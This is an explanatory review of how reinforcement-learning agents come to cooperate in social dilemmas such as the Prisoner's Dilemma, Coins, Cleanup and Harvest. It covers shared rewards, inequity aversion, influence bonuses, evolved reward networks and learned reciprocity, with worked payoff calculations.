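# How learning agents come to cooperate in social dilemmas through social rewards and learned incentives

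## Why do selfish learners fail in social dilemmas?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does so. In overfishing, for example, each boat earns more by landing a bigger catch, but the stock collapses if every boat does this. Economists, biologists and psychologists have long studied how people get out of such situations, and since at least the 1990s computer scientists have studied what happens when the parties are learning programs. Programs that learn only from their own rewards tend to end up in the bad outcome, so one large family of remedies changes the rewards.

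### Agents, rewards and policies

The agents are programs that learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. An agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into a probability for each available action. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of future rewards (the return), usually with a discount that makes later rewards count less than immediate ones. The environment reward is the reward from the task itself, before anyone adds a bonus or a penalty.

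Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, sort the training methods into two families. Value-based methods estimate how much reward each action leads to and then pick the best. Policy-gradient methods skip that step and shift the action probabilities directly, in the direction that raises expected reward:

∇J(θ) = E[ Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy, J for the expected return, π(a | s) for the probability of action a in state s, and Q(s, a) for the expected return after taking a in s. The agent tries different actions, and the formula raises the probability of those that tend to be followed by more reward.

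With several agents, the setting becomes a Markov game. All agents act at once, and their joint action, the current state of the world and some chance determine the next state and a separate reward for each agent. In most of the games below, each agent sees only the part of the world around it. An agent's reward depends on what everyone does, but its training can change only its own policy.

The simplest way to train such a group is to have each agent run an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treat the other agents as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this is correct when the other agents' policies are fixed, but not when all the agents are learning at the same time, because the environment then keeps changing in response. Independent learners of this kind are still the standard baseline. Here, "selfish learner"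 means an independent learner that receives only its own environment reward.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma as a learning problem

The smallest social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

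| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Suppose the partner cooperates. Cooperating then earns −1 and defecting earns 0, so cooperation costs 1. If the partner defects, the choice is between −3 and −2, and cooperation again costs 1. For the partner the same act is always worth 2: it lifts the partner's payoff from −3 to −1, or from −2 to 0. A single line therefore holds the whole table. Write c = 1 for an agent that cooperates and c = 0 for one that defects, and

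own reward = −2 − (own c) + 2 × (partner's c).

Now suppose the agent cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q. The agent's expected reward is −2 − p + 2q, and its slope with respect to p is −1. The partner's behaviour strongly affects the reward but not the slope. A policy-gradient learner follows the slope, so it lowers p at every update, whatever its partner does. The partner's own learning lowers q in the same way, and both end up with −2, when mutual cooperation would have given them −1 each. The group's total reward, −4 + p + q, has slope +1 in both probabilities, so each agent's selfish update reduces the total.

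This argument applies to a single round, or to players without memory. When the same two players meet repeatedly and remember the last round, cooperating now may lead the partner to cooperate later. Tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation and then copies the partner's previous move, earns −1 per round against itself, and a pair playing it can be in equilibrium. Selfish players could therefore reach a good outcome, and Foerster and colleagues tested whether they do. Their agents had five adjustable probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each possible result of the previous round, and future rewards counted nearly in full (a discount of 0.96 per round). Over 50 training runs, the selfish learners averaged −1.98 per round, almost exactly the payoff of permanent defection. This held both when the researchers computed the gradient exactly and when the agents estimated it from play.

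A likely reason is that a freshly initialised partner acts more or less at random and does not yet reciprocate cooperation. Cooperating then lowers an agent's immediate reward by 1 and brings no later benefit, so both agents learn to defect before reciprocity could start to benefit them. Foerster and colleagues attribute the failure to a related problem, which is that each learner treats the other as fixed even though it is learning too.

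### Which games count as social dilemmas

The Prisoner's Dilemma is one member of a class. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, define the class with four letters: R is the payoff to each player when both cooperate, P the payoff when both defect, S the payoff to a lone cooperator and T the payoff to a lone defector. A two-player game is a social dilemma when

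1. R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
2. R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being exploited;
3. 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
4. T > R ("greed") or P > S ("fear"), or both.

Greed and fear are names for inequalities and don't describe feelings. The payoffs above give R = −1, P = −2, S = −3 and T = 0, which satisfy all the conditions, including greed and fear.

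The fourth condition determines what a selfish learner does. For any game of this form, the slope of the agent's expected reward with respect to its probability of cooperating is −[q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)], which weights greed and fear by how often the partner cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both terms push towards defection. In Chicken, with R = 3, P = 0, S = 1 and T = 4 in Leibo and colleagues' version, only greed is present and the slope is 1 − 2q, so the learner moves towards cooperation when its partner mostly defects. In Stag Hunt, with R = 4, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 3, only fear is present and the slope is 2q − 1, so two learners that both start with a probability of cooperating above one half learn to cooperate fully without help. Selfish learners can therefore move towards cooperation in some social dilemmas, but not in a one-round game where greed and fear are both present.

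Fishing, like most situations that call for cooperation, involves more than a single choice between two actions. Leibo and colleagues argue that cooperativeness is a property of a whole policy rather than any one action, and that it usually comes in degrees. They define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game with two separate sets of policies, one counted as cooperative and the other as defecting. To check whether a game qualifies, one picks a policy from each set, plays them in all four combinations from a given starting state, and records the average long-run payoffs as R, P, S and T. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these payoffs satisfy the inequalities for at least some starting states.

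Under this definition, the researcher must sort policies into cooperators and defectors by choosing a measurable behaviour and setting thresholds on it, and some policies may fall in neither set. In Gathering, a game where two players collect apples and can knock each other out of play with a beam, Leibo and colleagues measured how often a policy fired the beam. They took cooperators from training runs where apples were plentiful or the beam did little harm, and defectors from runs where apples were scarce and the beam removed a rival for a long time. Most of the dilemmas this procedure produced were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

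One of their experiments shows why a matrix game doesn't capture everything that matters in the sequential version. Alongside Gathering, they trained agents on Wolfpack, in which two wolves earn more if both are near the prey when one of them catches it. Both games can have Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, yet larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. The extra capacity went to the behaviour that was harder to learn, which was hitting a moving rival with a beam rather than picking apples in Gathering, and hunting together rather than alone in Wolfpack. A remedy for a sequential dilemma has to make cooperation worth more to the agent, and the agent must also be able to learn how to cooperate.

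A payoff table becomes unwieldy with more than two players. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) instead plot two curves, which show a player's payoff from cooperating and from defecting against the number of other players who cooperate. The game is a dilemma if universal cooperation is better for a player than both universal defection and cooperating while the others defect, and if defecting yields more than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases. They call a dilemma "intertemporal" if defection is the best choice over a short horizon but does damage later. Such games are also hard because the learner has to connect a loss with something it did perhaps hundreds of steps earlier.

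### Coins, Cleanup and Harvest

Three games recur throughout the research on this subject. All are small two-dimensional grid worlds.

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) introduced the game Coins. Two players, one red and one blue, move around a five-by-five board on which red and blue coins appear. A player gets +1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Taking the other player's coin therefore has the same payoffs as defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a gain of 1 for oneself and a loss of 2 for the other player. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone. If both players grab whichever coin is nearest, half the coins they take are the wrong colour. Each coin then gives 1 point to the player who takes it and takes an average of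 1 point from the other, so both players can expect a score of zero.

In Lerer and Peysakhovich's 100 training runs, selfish learners came to collect coins of every colour. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) trained independent learners on a version of the game in which one player's coins are worth more than the other's. Those agents also picked up coins indiscriminately, and their average return converged to zero.

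Cleanup is a public-goods problem, meaning that somebody has to pay a private cost to supply something everyone enjoys. In the version of Hughes and colleagues five agents earn +1 for each apple they eat in a field. The apples depend on a river elsewhere on the map. Waste enters the river with probability 0.5 at every step until it covers 40% of the water, and the more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow. At saturation none grow, and each episode starts just past that point. Agents can remove waste with a cleaning beam, but cleaning earns nothing, and an agent at the river is not eating. Each agent does best by standing in the field while others clean; if all five do so, nobody eats. (The supplement to the paper prints the growth probability as 0.125x for a saturation of x, which taken literally would make apples more common as the river gets dirtier. The main text has the opposite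 rule, and only the opposite rule produces the dilemma.)

In Harvest, the apples are there from the start, and the agents have to refrain from eating too many. The game began as the commons game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). Each apple is again worth +1. In the parameters that Hughes and colleagues give, an empty spot regrows an apple with probability 0.05 per step if three or more apples remain within two squares, 0.02 if two remain, 0.005 if one remains, and zero if none do. A new apple therefore takes about 20 steps to grow in a dense patch and about 200 beside a single remaining apple. If agents strip a patch bare, it stays bare until the episode ends at step 1,000. The agent that eats the last apple gets the full +1, but all the agents lose the apples that the patch would have regrown.

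Perolat and colleagues' training curves for this game show that learning can reduce how much a group collects. A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. Twelve agents together at first moved at random and harvested poorly, so the apples stayed plentiful. As the agents became more skilled, the stock began to collapse in every episode. At the low point, after roughly 1,500 episodes, they gathered less than half of what they had collected when acting randomly. Returns later recovered to slightly above the original level, once the agents had learned to tag one another out of the game for 25 steps at a time, which left fewer agents harvesting.

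These games come in different versions, which matters when comparing results. Perolat and colleagues gave agents a beam that temporarily removes a rival, whereas the beam in Hughes and colleagues' Cleanup and Harvest imposes a fine. The number of agents and the map size also vary, and some later experiments use a reduced Cleanup or a much simpler game, Escape Room.

### Measuring how a group does

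Return is the obvious measure of a single agent's performance, but Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number is enough for several agents. They proposed a set of measures that Hughes and colleagues largely adopted.

Collective return is the sum of all agents' environment rewards over an episode. Some papers divide it by episode length or the number of agents, which changes the scale but not the ranking as long as both stay fixed.

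Equality compares the agents' individual returns. If Rᵢ is the return of agent i and there are N agents,

E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ).

E is 1 when all agents get equal returns, and 0.2 when one agent out of five takes everything. The formula requires returns that are not negative. For two players with returns of 0 and −3, it gives a meaningless value of 1.5, and in Coins the denominator can be zero. The measure therefore suits games such as Cleanup and Harvest, as long as penalties do not push returns below zero.

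Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect positive rewards. In a 1,000-step episode of Harvest, a group that harvests steadily scores around 500, while one that harvests everything in the first 200 steps scores below 200.

A group can do well on one measure and badly on another. In Cleanup, two agents who only clean while three others eat may produce an excellent collective return but poor equality. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the two cleaners have any reason to keep cleaning.

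### Why not pay everyone the group total?

A natural fix for selfish learning is to give every agent the sum of all rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the slope of this total is +1 for both players, so both learn to cooperate. In Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained pairs of agents on the summed reward. These agents learned to take only their own coins and averaged 68 points each per game, compared with 2 for selfishly trained pairs. Lerer and Peysakhovich also note that such training inherits the convergence guarantees of single-agent learning, because it amounts to one agent controlling both players. A shared reward is a serious option for a designer who owns every agent and can exclude outside agents, at least while the group is small.

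In larger groups, it is hard for agents to learn from a single shared reward. Du and colleagues explain that when one agent does something useful while another does something unhelpful, the shared reward cannot show which of them earned it. In Cleanup, an agent that idles while the others work receives the same reward as they do. Its own contribution still affects the total, but the variation caused by the other agents obscures it, and Hughes and colleagues observe that this gets worse as the number of agents grows. They call this the lazy agent problem and describe naive optimisation of the group reward as ineffective because of it.

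Agents trained on a shared reward are also easy to exploit. Lerer and Peysakhovich matched their cooperative Coins agents with selfish ones. Against a selfish partner, a cooperator scored 58 points less than another selfish agent would have scored in its place, and the partner gained 41 points by exploiting it instead of cooperating. These differences imply scores of about 109 for the exploiter and about −56 for the cooperator. The researchers then trained a new selfish learner alongside a cooperative agent whose policy was fixed, and the learner came to exploit it. The cooperators had trained only with partners who shared their reward, so they were not prepared for exploitation. Hughes and colleagues make the more general point that agents trained on a group reward overfit to their co-players' outcomes.

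Finally, rewarding agents for the group's total reward requires knowing that total. Hughes and colleagues mention privacy as one reason agents might not have access to it, and Demir and colleagues stress that in realistic settings an agent often cannot see what others receive, particularly after training. Several of the subtler remedies have the same problem, because a reward for fairness also depends on knowing how the others are doing. Agents with different owners pose a further problem that more information cannot solve, because each owner would prefer its own agent to be the selfish one.

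### Three places to change the incentives

The alternatives differ in where the extra reward comes from, and the Prisoner's Dilemma shows how large it has to be in each case.

An intrinsic social reward is an extra reward, computed inside the agent, that depends on how others fare or behave. If an agent adds w times its partner's reward to its own, the slope becomes −1 + 2w, and the agent learns to cooperate when w exceeds one half. This game therefore doesn't require agents to maximize the full group total (w = 1). In 2019, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues gave agents an intrinsic reward for reciprocity, that is, for answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection.

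Reward can pass between agents. If the partner gives the agent x of its own reward each time the agent cooperates, the slope becomes −1 + x, so the agent learns to cooperate when x is above 1. The agent's cooperation is worth 2 to the partner, so the partner also gains if x is below 2. Any x between 1 and 2 therefore benefits both, although the partner has to start giving rewards before the agent has learned to respond. In 2020 Yang, Li and colleagues built agents that learn how much reward to give one another, using a method called Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO).

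It can also come from a planner, a central designer that sets incentives for a group and is often itself a learning system. A bonus for cooperating or a fine for defecting works if it is larger than 1. Someone has to fund a bonus, and both require a planner that can distinguish cooperation from defection.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, we can read these thresholds off the payoff table. Cleanup has no such table because the value of removing one piece of waste depends on how dirty the river is, who is in the field, and what four other agents do over the next few hundred steps.

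## Can agents be given a built-in concern for others?

The simplest way to build in concern for others is to add a share of everyone else's reward to the agent's own, as shown earlier. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested shares from 0 to 2 with groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest. A share of 0.85 worked best in both games, and the groups collected more than selfish learners did. But individual returns were extremely unequal. In Cleanup, every solution that earned the group more than 20 points left at least one agent with a return of zero or below. Probably some agents cleaned while others ate, and a reward that counts only the total gives no agent a reason to change this division of work.

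Inequity aversion, the reward that Hughes and colleagues gave their agents, responds to the gaps between agents instead.

### Guilt and envy as reward terms

The idea comes from economics. In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of people who dislike unequal outcomes, whether they have less or more than others. It fits behaviour in laboratory games that self-interest alone does not explain. In the dictator game, for instance, one person receives some money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger. A selfish player would give nothing, but most people offer between 10% and 50%.

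In a game with N players, where player i gets the payoff rᵢ, the model gives that player the utility

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The first sum adds up how far the player is behind each of the others, and the second how far it is ahead. Hughes and colleagues call the two penalties envy and guilt, though a program computes them by subtraction. The weights α and β set the strength of envy and guilt, respectively. Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is larger than β for most people, but later evidence is mixed.

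The formula assumes that each player gets a single payoff. In Harvest, agents eat at different moments, so a step-by-step comparison would put an agent ahead only on the exact step when it eats. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade over time:

eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t−1) + rⱼ(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is a second setting that controls the fading. The totals replace the payoffs inside the two sums, and the agent still receives its own environment reward in full. (The paper prints the guilt term with a wrong index. Du and colleagues give the correct version.)

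Even small weights can have large effects because each reward stays in the fading total for many steps. If γλ is 0.9, an apple adds 1 to its eater's total at first, 0.9 on the next step and 0.81 on the one after that, which eventually sums to 10. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with β = 0.05 and α = 5. With that β, an agent that stays ahead of everyone would lose 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to guilt for each apple, or half the apple's value. Envy would reduce an agent's reward far more. If one of four co-players is ahead and eats another apple, the envious agent loses 5/4 × 10 = 12.5 over the following steps.

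Hughes and colleagues built three small games to check that the reward produces recognisable behaviour. In each game, two agents sit in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button. Selfish agents never pressed it. Guilt-averse agents gave apples away, even when this reduced their own supply. Envious agents satisfied their inequity aversion by pressing a button that destroyed a richer partner's apples, which gained them nothing except a smaller gap.

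### Two stable outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma

With the payoffs used earlier, equal outcomes carry no penalty, and a lone defector ends up 3 points ahead of its partner. The agent's reward, including guilt and envy, is then:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1 | −3 − 3α |
| **Defect** | −3β | −2 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better when −1 > −3β, or β > 1/3. Against a defector, defecting gives −2 and cooperating gives at most −3, so no amount of guilt makes cooperating better, and envy makes it worse still. Enough guilt therefore removes greed but not fear, which turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. Giving each agent a large enough share of its partner's reward, by contrast, makes cooperating the better choice whatever the partner does.

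Which outcome a pair of learners reaches depends on where they start. If the partner cooperates with probability q, the slope of the agent's expected reward with respect to its own probability of cooperating is

q(3β − 1) − (1 − q)(1 + 3α)

For two learners that start by cooperating half the time, this is positive only if β > α + 2/3. With no envy, a guilt weight of 0.5 makes cooperation stable but is too small for the pair to reach it from that starting point. If α is larger than β, as Fehr and Schmidt expected of most people, such a pair always learns to defect. Envy can only do harm in this game because the agents have no way to punish each other.

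### Guilt works in Cleanup and envy in Harvest

In Cleanup and Harvest, agents can punish each other with a fining beam. An agent loses 1 point when its beam hits another agent, and the target loses 50. Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with either guilt or envy, and guilt and envy had nearly opposite effects in the two games.

In Cleanup, when all the agents in a group were guilt-averse, two of them came to clean large amounts of waste consistently, and the collective return was high. Envious agents cooperated no more than selfish ones. In Harvest, five guilt-averse agents did only slightly better than selfish ones, while envy helped much more, even when only one of the five agents had it. The envious agent fined the others for overharvesting, and the group's harvest became sustainable. Jaques and colleagues list final collective rewards of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest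 for inequity aversion, compared with 89 and 485 for their own selfish learners.

Hughes and colleagues explain the difference by what agents learn from each penalty. In Cleanup, a guilt-averse agent that is ahead can shrink the gap by cleaning, because cleaning makes apples grow for others to eat. Fining a free-rider does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, agents need to learn restraint, and guilt is a noisy signal for this because the gaps between agents depend on a quickly changing layout of apples. A fine, by contrast, is imposed when and where the overharvesting happens.

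They also give a theoretical reason that matches the Prisoner's Dilemma above. A defector's guilt grows with the number of cooperators it is earning more than, so guilt can sustain existing cooperation but is less able to start it. Agents learning Cleanup produce several cooperators early on, whereas in Harvest they first learn to grab apples.

The penalties also have to be prompt. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup, its benefit disappeared. In Harvest, envy led to effective policing only if the penalty coincided with the overconsumption. Inequity aversion therefore changes which outcomes an agent prefers and also gives it an immediate penalty, for being ahead or behind, that stands in for a much later loss.

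Both remedies have drawbacks. Every successful fine in Harvest destroys 51 points, the value of 51 apples, and Hughes and colleagues call the resulting cooperation "grossly inefficient". Guilt avoids this waste, but it works only when nearly everyone has it. They describe guilt-averse agents as quite exploitable, since cooperation in Cleanup depended on every agent in the group being guilt-averse. Someone also has to decide which agents get which penalty and how strong it should be, and every agent has to see every other agent's running total.

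### Rewarding influence on others

Jaques and colleagues wanted a social reward that works without access to anyone else's rewards. Their agents get a bonus for affecting what others do:

cₖ = Σⱼ D[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

The first probability describes how agent j would act given what agent k just did. The second describes how j would act on average across k's possible actions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose k moves or stays put with equal probability, and j heads for the apple field with probability 0.9 if k moves and 0.1 if k stays. On average, j heads there half the time. When k moves, k's bonus is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If j ignores k, the bonus is zero.

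In the first version of the experiment, some agents received this bonus and could influence only agents that did not receive it. The training program computed the bonus using direct access to the other agents' policies. One influencer in Cleanup learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so agents that could not see the field could tell from its movements whether apples had grown.

A second version let every agent send symbols to the others and applied the bonus to these messages. In a third, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and computed its own bonus from those predictions, so it didn't need access to their policies. The final collective rewards were as follows:

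| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish learners | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, first version | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence from predicted actions | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat selfish learning, but none beats inequity aversion in both games. The inequity-aversion scores come from Hughes and colleagues' separate experiments, so small differences mean little. Jaques and colleagues report results from the best settings found in a search, with five training runs each. In Harvest, they left out runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because having one fewer harvester raises the group's total.

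It is doubtful that the influence bonus amounts to concern for others. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that it rewards any effect on other agents' actions, whether or not it benefits them. Jaques and colleagues tested whether one agent would free another from a locked box. Selfish agents never did, while agents with the influence bonus did in 88% of episodes. But freeing a trapped agent changes its behaviour a great deal, and locking it up might earn a similar bonus. The apples in this test also never ran out, so the freed agent took nothing from its rescuer.

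Jaques and colleagues accept that influence can be uncooperative, but argue that messages avoid this problem. The listener learns to act from its environment reward alone, so it should come to ignore messages that do not help it. They found that agents whose actions responded more to messages also earned more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. The argument depends on the agents meeting repeatedly, as they did in these experiments, because a sender that misleads a listener in a single encounter loses no future influence.

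### Evolving the social reward

Hughes and colleagues found their weights by trying many combinations. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, used evolution to find the social reward instead. Each agent had a policy network that chose its actions and a reward network with only two hidden units. The reward network took in the fading reward totals of all five players and produced a number that was added to the agent's environment reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusted the policy from step to step, while evolution changed the reward networks much more slowly, by copying those of successful agents and making small random changes.

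Without reward networks, a population of 50 agents earned a total return of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. A group gets that Harvest score by collecting apples as fast as it can. Wang and colleagues then gave each agent its own reward network, matched agents at random and selected the networks by their agents' individual returns. Total returns did not improve in Cleanup and improved moderately in Harvest. Wang and colleagues conclude that networks selected this way tend to evolve to be selfish. An agent whose network leads it to do the cleaning provides apples for four others that may not clean, and if they earn more, evolution copies their networks.

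One of the two changes that fixed this was to match agents by how cooperative they had recently been, measured in Cleanup by how often they cleaned and in Harvest by how far their return fell below the group average. Cooperators then met mostly other cooperators, and the groups reached high returns. Matching did not help agents without reward networks, so the improvement required both. Matching also requires a reliable measure of cooperativeness, which is seldom available.

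The second change kept the random matching but evolved policies and reward networks in separate populations. All five players in an episode used the same reward network. Evolution still selected policies by individual return, but it selected reward networks by the whole group's return. A selfish reward network no longer gained from being matched with generous ones, because every player had the same network. These groups did as well as those matched by cooperativeness, and about as well as Hughes and colleagues' hand-tuned agents. Du and colleagues interpret this as group selection, and regard the failure of individual selection as expected.

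The evolved network was simpler in Cleanup than in Harvest, and Wang and colleagues interpret the Cleanup network as making other agents' rewards rewarding in themselves. In Harvest, the two hidden units had large weights of opposite sign, perhaps because the agents also had to restrain overharvesting. This difference fits Hughes and colleagues' finding that no single social reward suits both games.

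### Equality among unequal agents

Inequity aversion treats a gap in rewards as evidence that somebody is taking advantage. If agents differ in what they can earn, there may be a gap even when everyone cooperates. Demir and colleagues illustrate this with the Prisoner's Dilemma above, in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. The choices and their consequences are the same as before, but the payoffs are now:

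| | Second prisoner cooperates | Second prisoner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **First defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

The first prisoner is ahead in every cell. If both have inequity aversion with β above 1/3, guilt now makes cooperating the first prisoner's better choice whatever the second does. The second prisoner is always behind, so it never feels guilt, and envy adds 3α to its advantage from defecting. Mutual cooperation was stable between equals, but now the only stable outcome is that the first prisoner cooperates and the second defects.

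Demir and colleagues propose three corrections. The first is to rescale each agent's fading total to its own range, by subtracting the lowest value so far and dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest values so far. In the example, mutual cooperation then scores 0.67 for both prisoners and mutual defection 0.33. With these scores in the envy and guilt terms, mutual cooperation is stable again. However, β must now exceed 1 because the largest possible gap has shrunk from 3 to 1, so a weight that works on one payoff scale can fail on another.

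The second correction gives each agent its own multiplier on social penalties, so that agents with more effect on the others can face stricter standards. The third removes the need for agents to see everyone's totals. Instead, they estimate how the others are doing, update those estimates when another agent is in view, and pass on what they know about agents that are out of view.

Demir and colleagues tested the corrections on versions of Coins and Harvest in which one type of agent earned 1.5 points per item and the other 0.5. In Harvest, ordinary inequity aversion penalised the low earners so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. They also tried social value orientation, a related reward that penalises an agent when the ratio between the others' average reward and its own differs from a target. With equality as the target, the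 low earners used their beams mainly against the high earners, which narrowed the gap. With the corrections, both types cooperated in Harvest and were out of play equally often. In Coins, corrected inequity aversion led both agents to collect only their own coins.

These results support the objection to raw equality but leave open what should replace it. Demir and colleagues compared the full set of corrections with the original methods, so the contribution of each is unclear. They also set the multipliers by hand. In Coins these were 4 for the low earner and 12 for the high earner, which changes the strength of the social reward as well as its fairness. Because agents are measured against their own past range, an agent that has never done well has a low maximum and can appear to be thriving while earning very little. This correction is better suited to differences that a designer is willing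 to accept, such as a machine's smaller capacity, than to differences that cooperation was supposed to remove.

### Who would choose a social reward?

In all these experiments, the researchers chose either the social reward or the evolutionary selection rule that produced it. If agents have different owners, each owner makes that choice for its own agent. Du and colleagues note that such methods rely on agents adopting preferences beyond self-interest.

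In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, an owner who cares only about environment reward does better with a selfish agent if the partner always cooperates, because the selfish agent earns 0 and a cooperative one earns −1. A guilt-averse partner that continues to learn is harder to exploit, because it will eventually respond to defection by defecting. The selfish agent then earns −2, whereas a guilt-averse agent might have earned −1 if both had started out cooperative enough. But if the partner's policy is fixed after training with cooperators, as it may be in a finished product, the selfish agent can keep earning 0.

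Selfishness is more tempting in larger groups, because the others cannot stop cooperating with one free-rider without also stopping with each other. Wang and colleagues' random matching comes closest to testing what separate owners would do. Each reward network survived according to what its own agent earned, and the networks became selfish. Their shared network solved the problem by removing individual agents' choice. An owner who keeps that choice risks less with a social reward that depends on how others behave, such as Eccles and colleagues' reward for reciprocity.

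## Can agents learn to reciprocate?

The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reported on a computer tournament in which strategies, mostly from experts in game theory, played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against one another. Tit-for-tat won, and it later won a second tournament. It never outscores its partner within a match, because it defects only after the partner has done so. It won on total score by reaching cooperation with many partners, so its success depended partly on which strategies it met.

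With the payoffs used earlier, a selfish learner that cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner loses 1 in the current round but gains 2 in the next, because the partner copies its move. If the learner discounts the next round by γ, the net effect of cooperating is −1 + 2γ, which is positive when γ is above one half. With Foerster and colleagues' discount of 0.96, it is 0.92. Ordinary selfish learning then leads to cooperation, with no change to the learner's reward.

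Partial reciprocity may not be enough. If the partner's probability of cooperating rises by only ρ after the learner cooperates, the net effect is −1 + 2γρ, so ρ must exceed 0.52 at the same discount factor for the net effect to be positive. Delay also weakens the effect, because a response that comes d rounds later is weighted by γ^d.

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, start from four features that Axelrod identified in tit-for-tat. It is nice (it starts by cooperating), clear (a partner can easily understand it and adapt), provocable (it retaliates against defection) and forgiving (it returns to cooperation when the partner does). An agent with these features is hard to build for a game like Coins or Cleanup. A single move there is just a step or a turn, and cooperation shows only over many moves, so the agent cannot reciprocate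 by copying its partner's last move.

### Switching between two trained policies

Lerer and Peysakhovich solved this for two players with a method they call approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Before the game, they train a cooperative policy on the sum of both players' rewards and a defecting policy on individual rewards. The agent starts the game with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of how much its partner has gained by defecting. It estimates each gain by simulating how the game would continue. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the defecting policy for long enough to cancel the gain, then cooperates again.

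In Coins this produced near-perfect cooperation, but Eccles and colleagues point out several limits. The preparation requires knowledge of the other player's rewards, and the simulations require a good model of the game. The agent also has only two ways to behave, although most cooperation comes in degrees. In a larger group, it may be unclear what the cooperative policy is. For example, a group in Cleanup collects the most when some agents clean and others eat, so training on the group total does not produce a single policy for judging every agent.

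### Matching a leader's niceness

Eccles and colleagues instead train two kinds of agent at the same time. The innovator is an ordinary selfish learner. The imitator uses the same learning algorithm but also gets an intrinsic social reward for being as nice to the innovator as the innovator is to it. If this works, the imitator soon responds to selfish acts with selfish acts of its own, so the innovator learns to cooperate out of self-interest.

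Niceness is an estimate of how one agent's action changes another agent's future reward. For an action a that the innovator takes in state s, it is

n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the imitator's expected discounted return given the innovator's state, and Q(s, a) is the expected return given both that state and the innovator's action. Suppose the innovator in Coins is next to a coin of the imitator's colour, and it takes such coins half the time. Taking the coin gives the imitator a reward of −2. If we ignore all other rewards, V is −1, while Q is −2 if the innovator takes the coin and 0 if it leaves it. The niceness of each action is Q − V, which is −1 for taking the coin and +1 for leaving it.

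The imitator responds to a course of behaviour, so the method adds up the niceness of all the actions so far, with older ones counting less:

N(T) = Σᵢ γ^(t−i) n(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here T is the agent's trajectory, meaning its states and actions up to the current step t. Eccles and colleagues set γ to 0.95 in every experiment, so an action loses half its weight after about 14 steps. A larger γ makes the imitator slower to forgive. The imitator's intrinsic reward is

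r = −(N(imitator) − N(innovator))²

After the theft in the example, the innovator's niceness is −1 and the imitator's is 0, which gives a penalty of 1. The imitator can remove the penalty by taking one of the innovator's coins. If it doesn't, the penalty shrinks to about a quarter within 14 steps.

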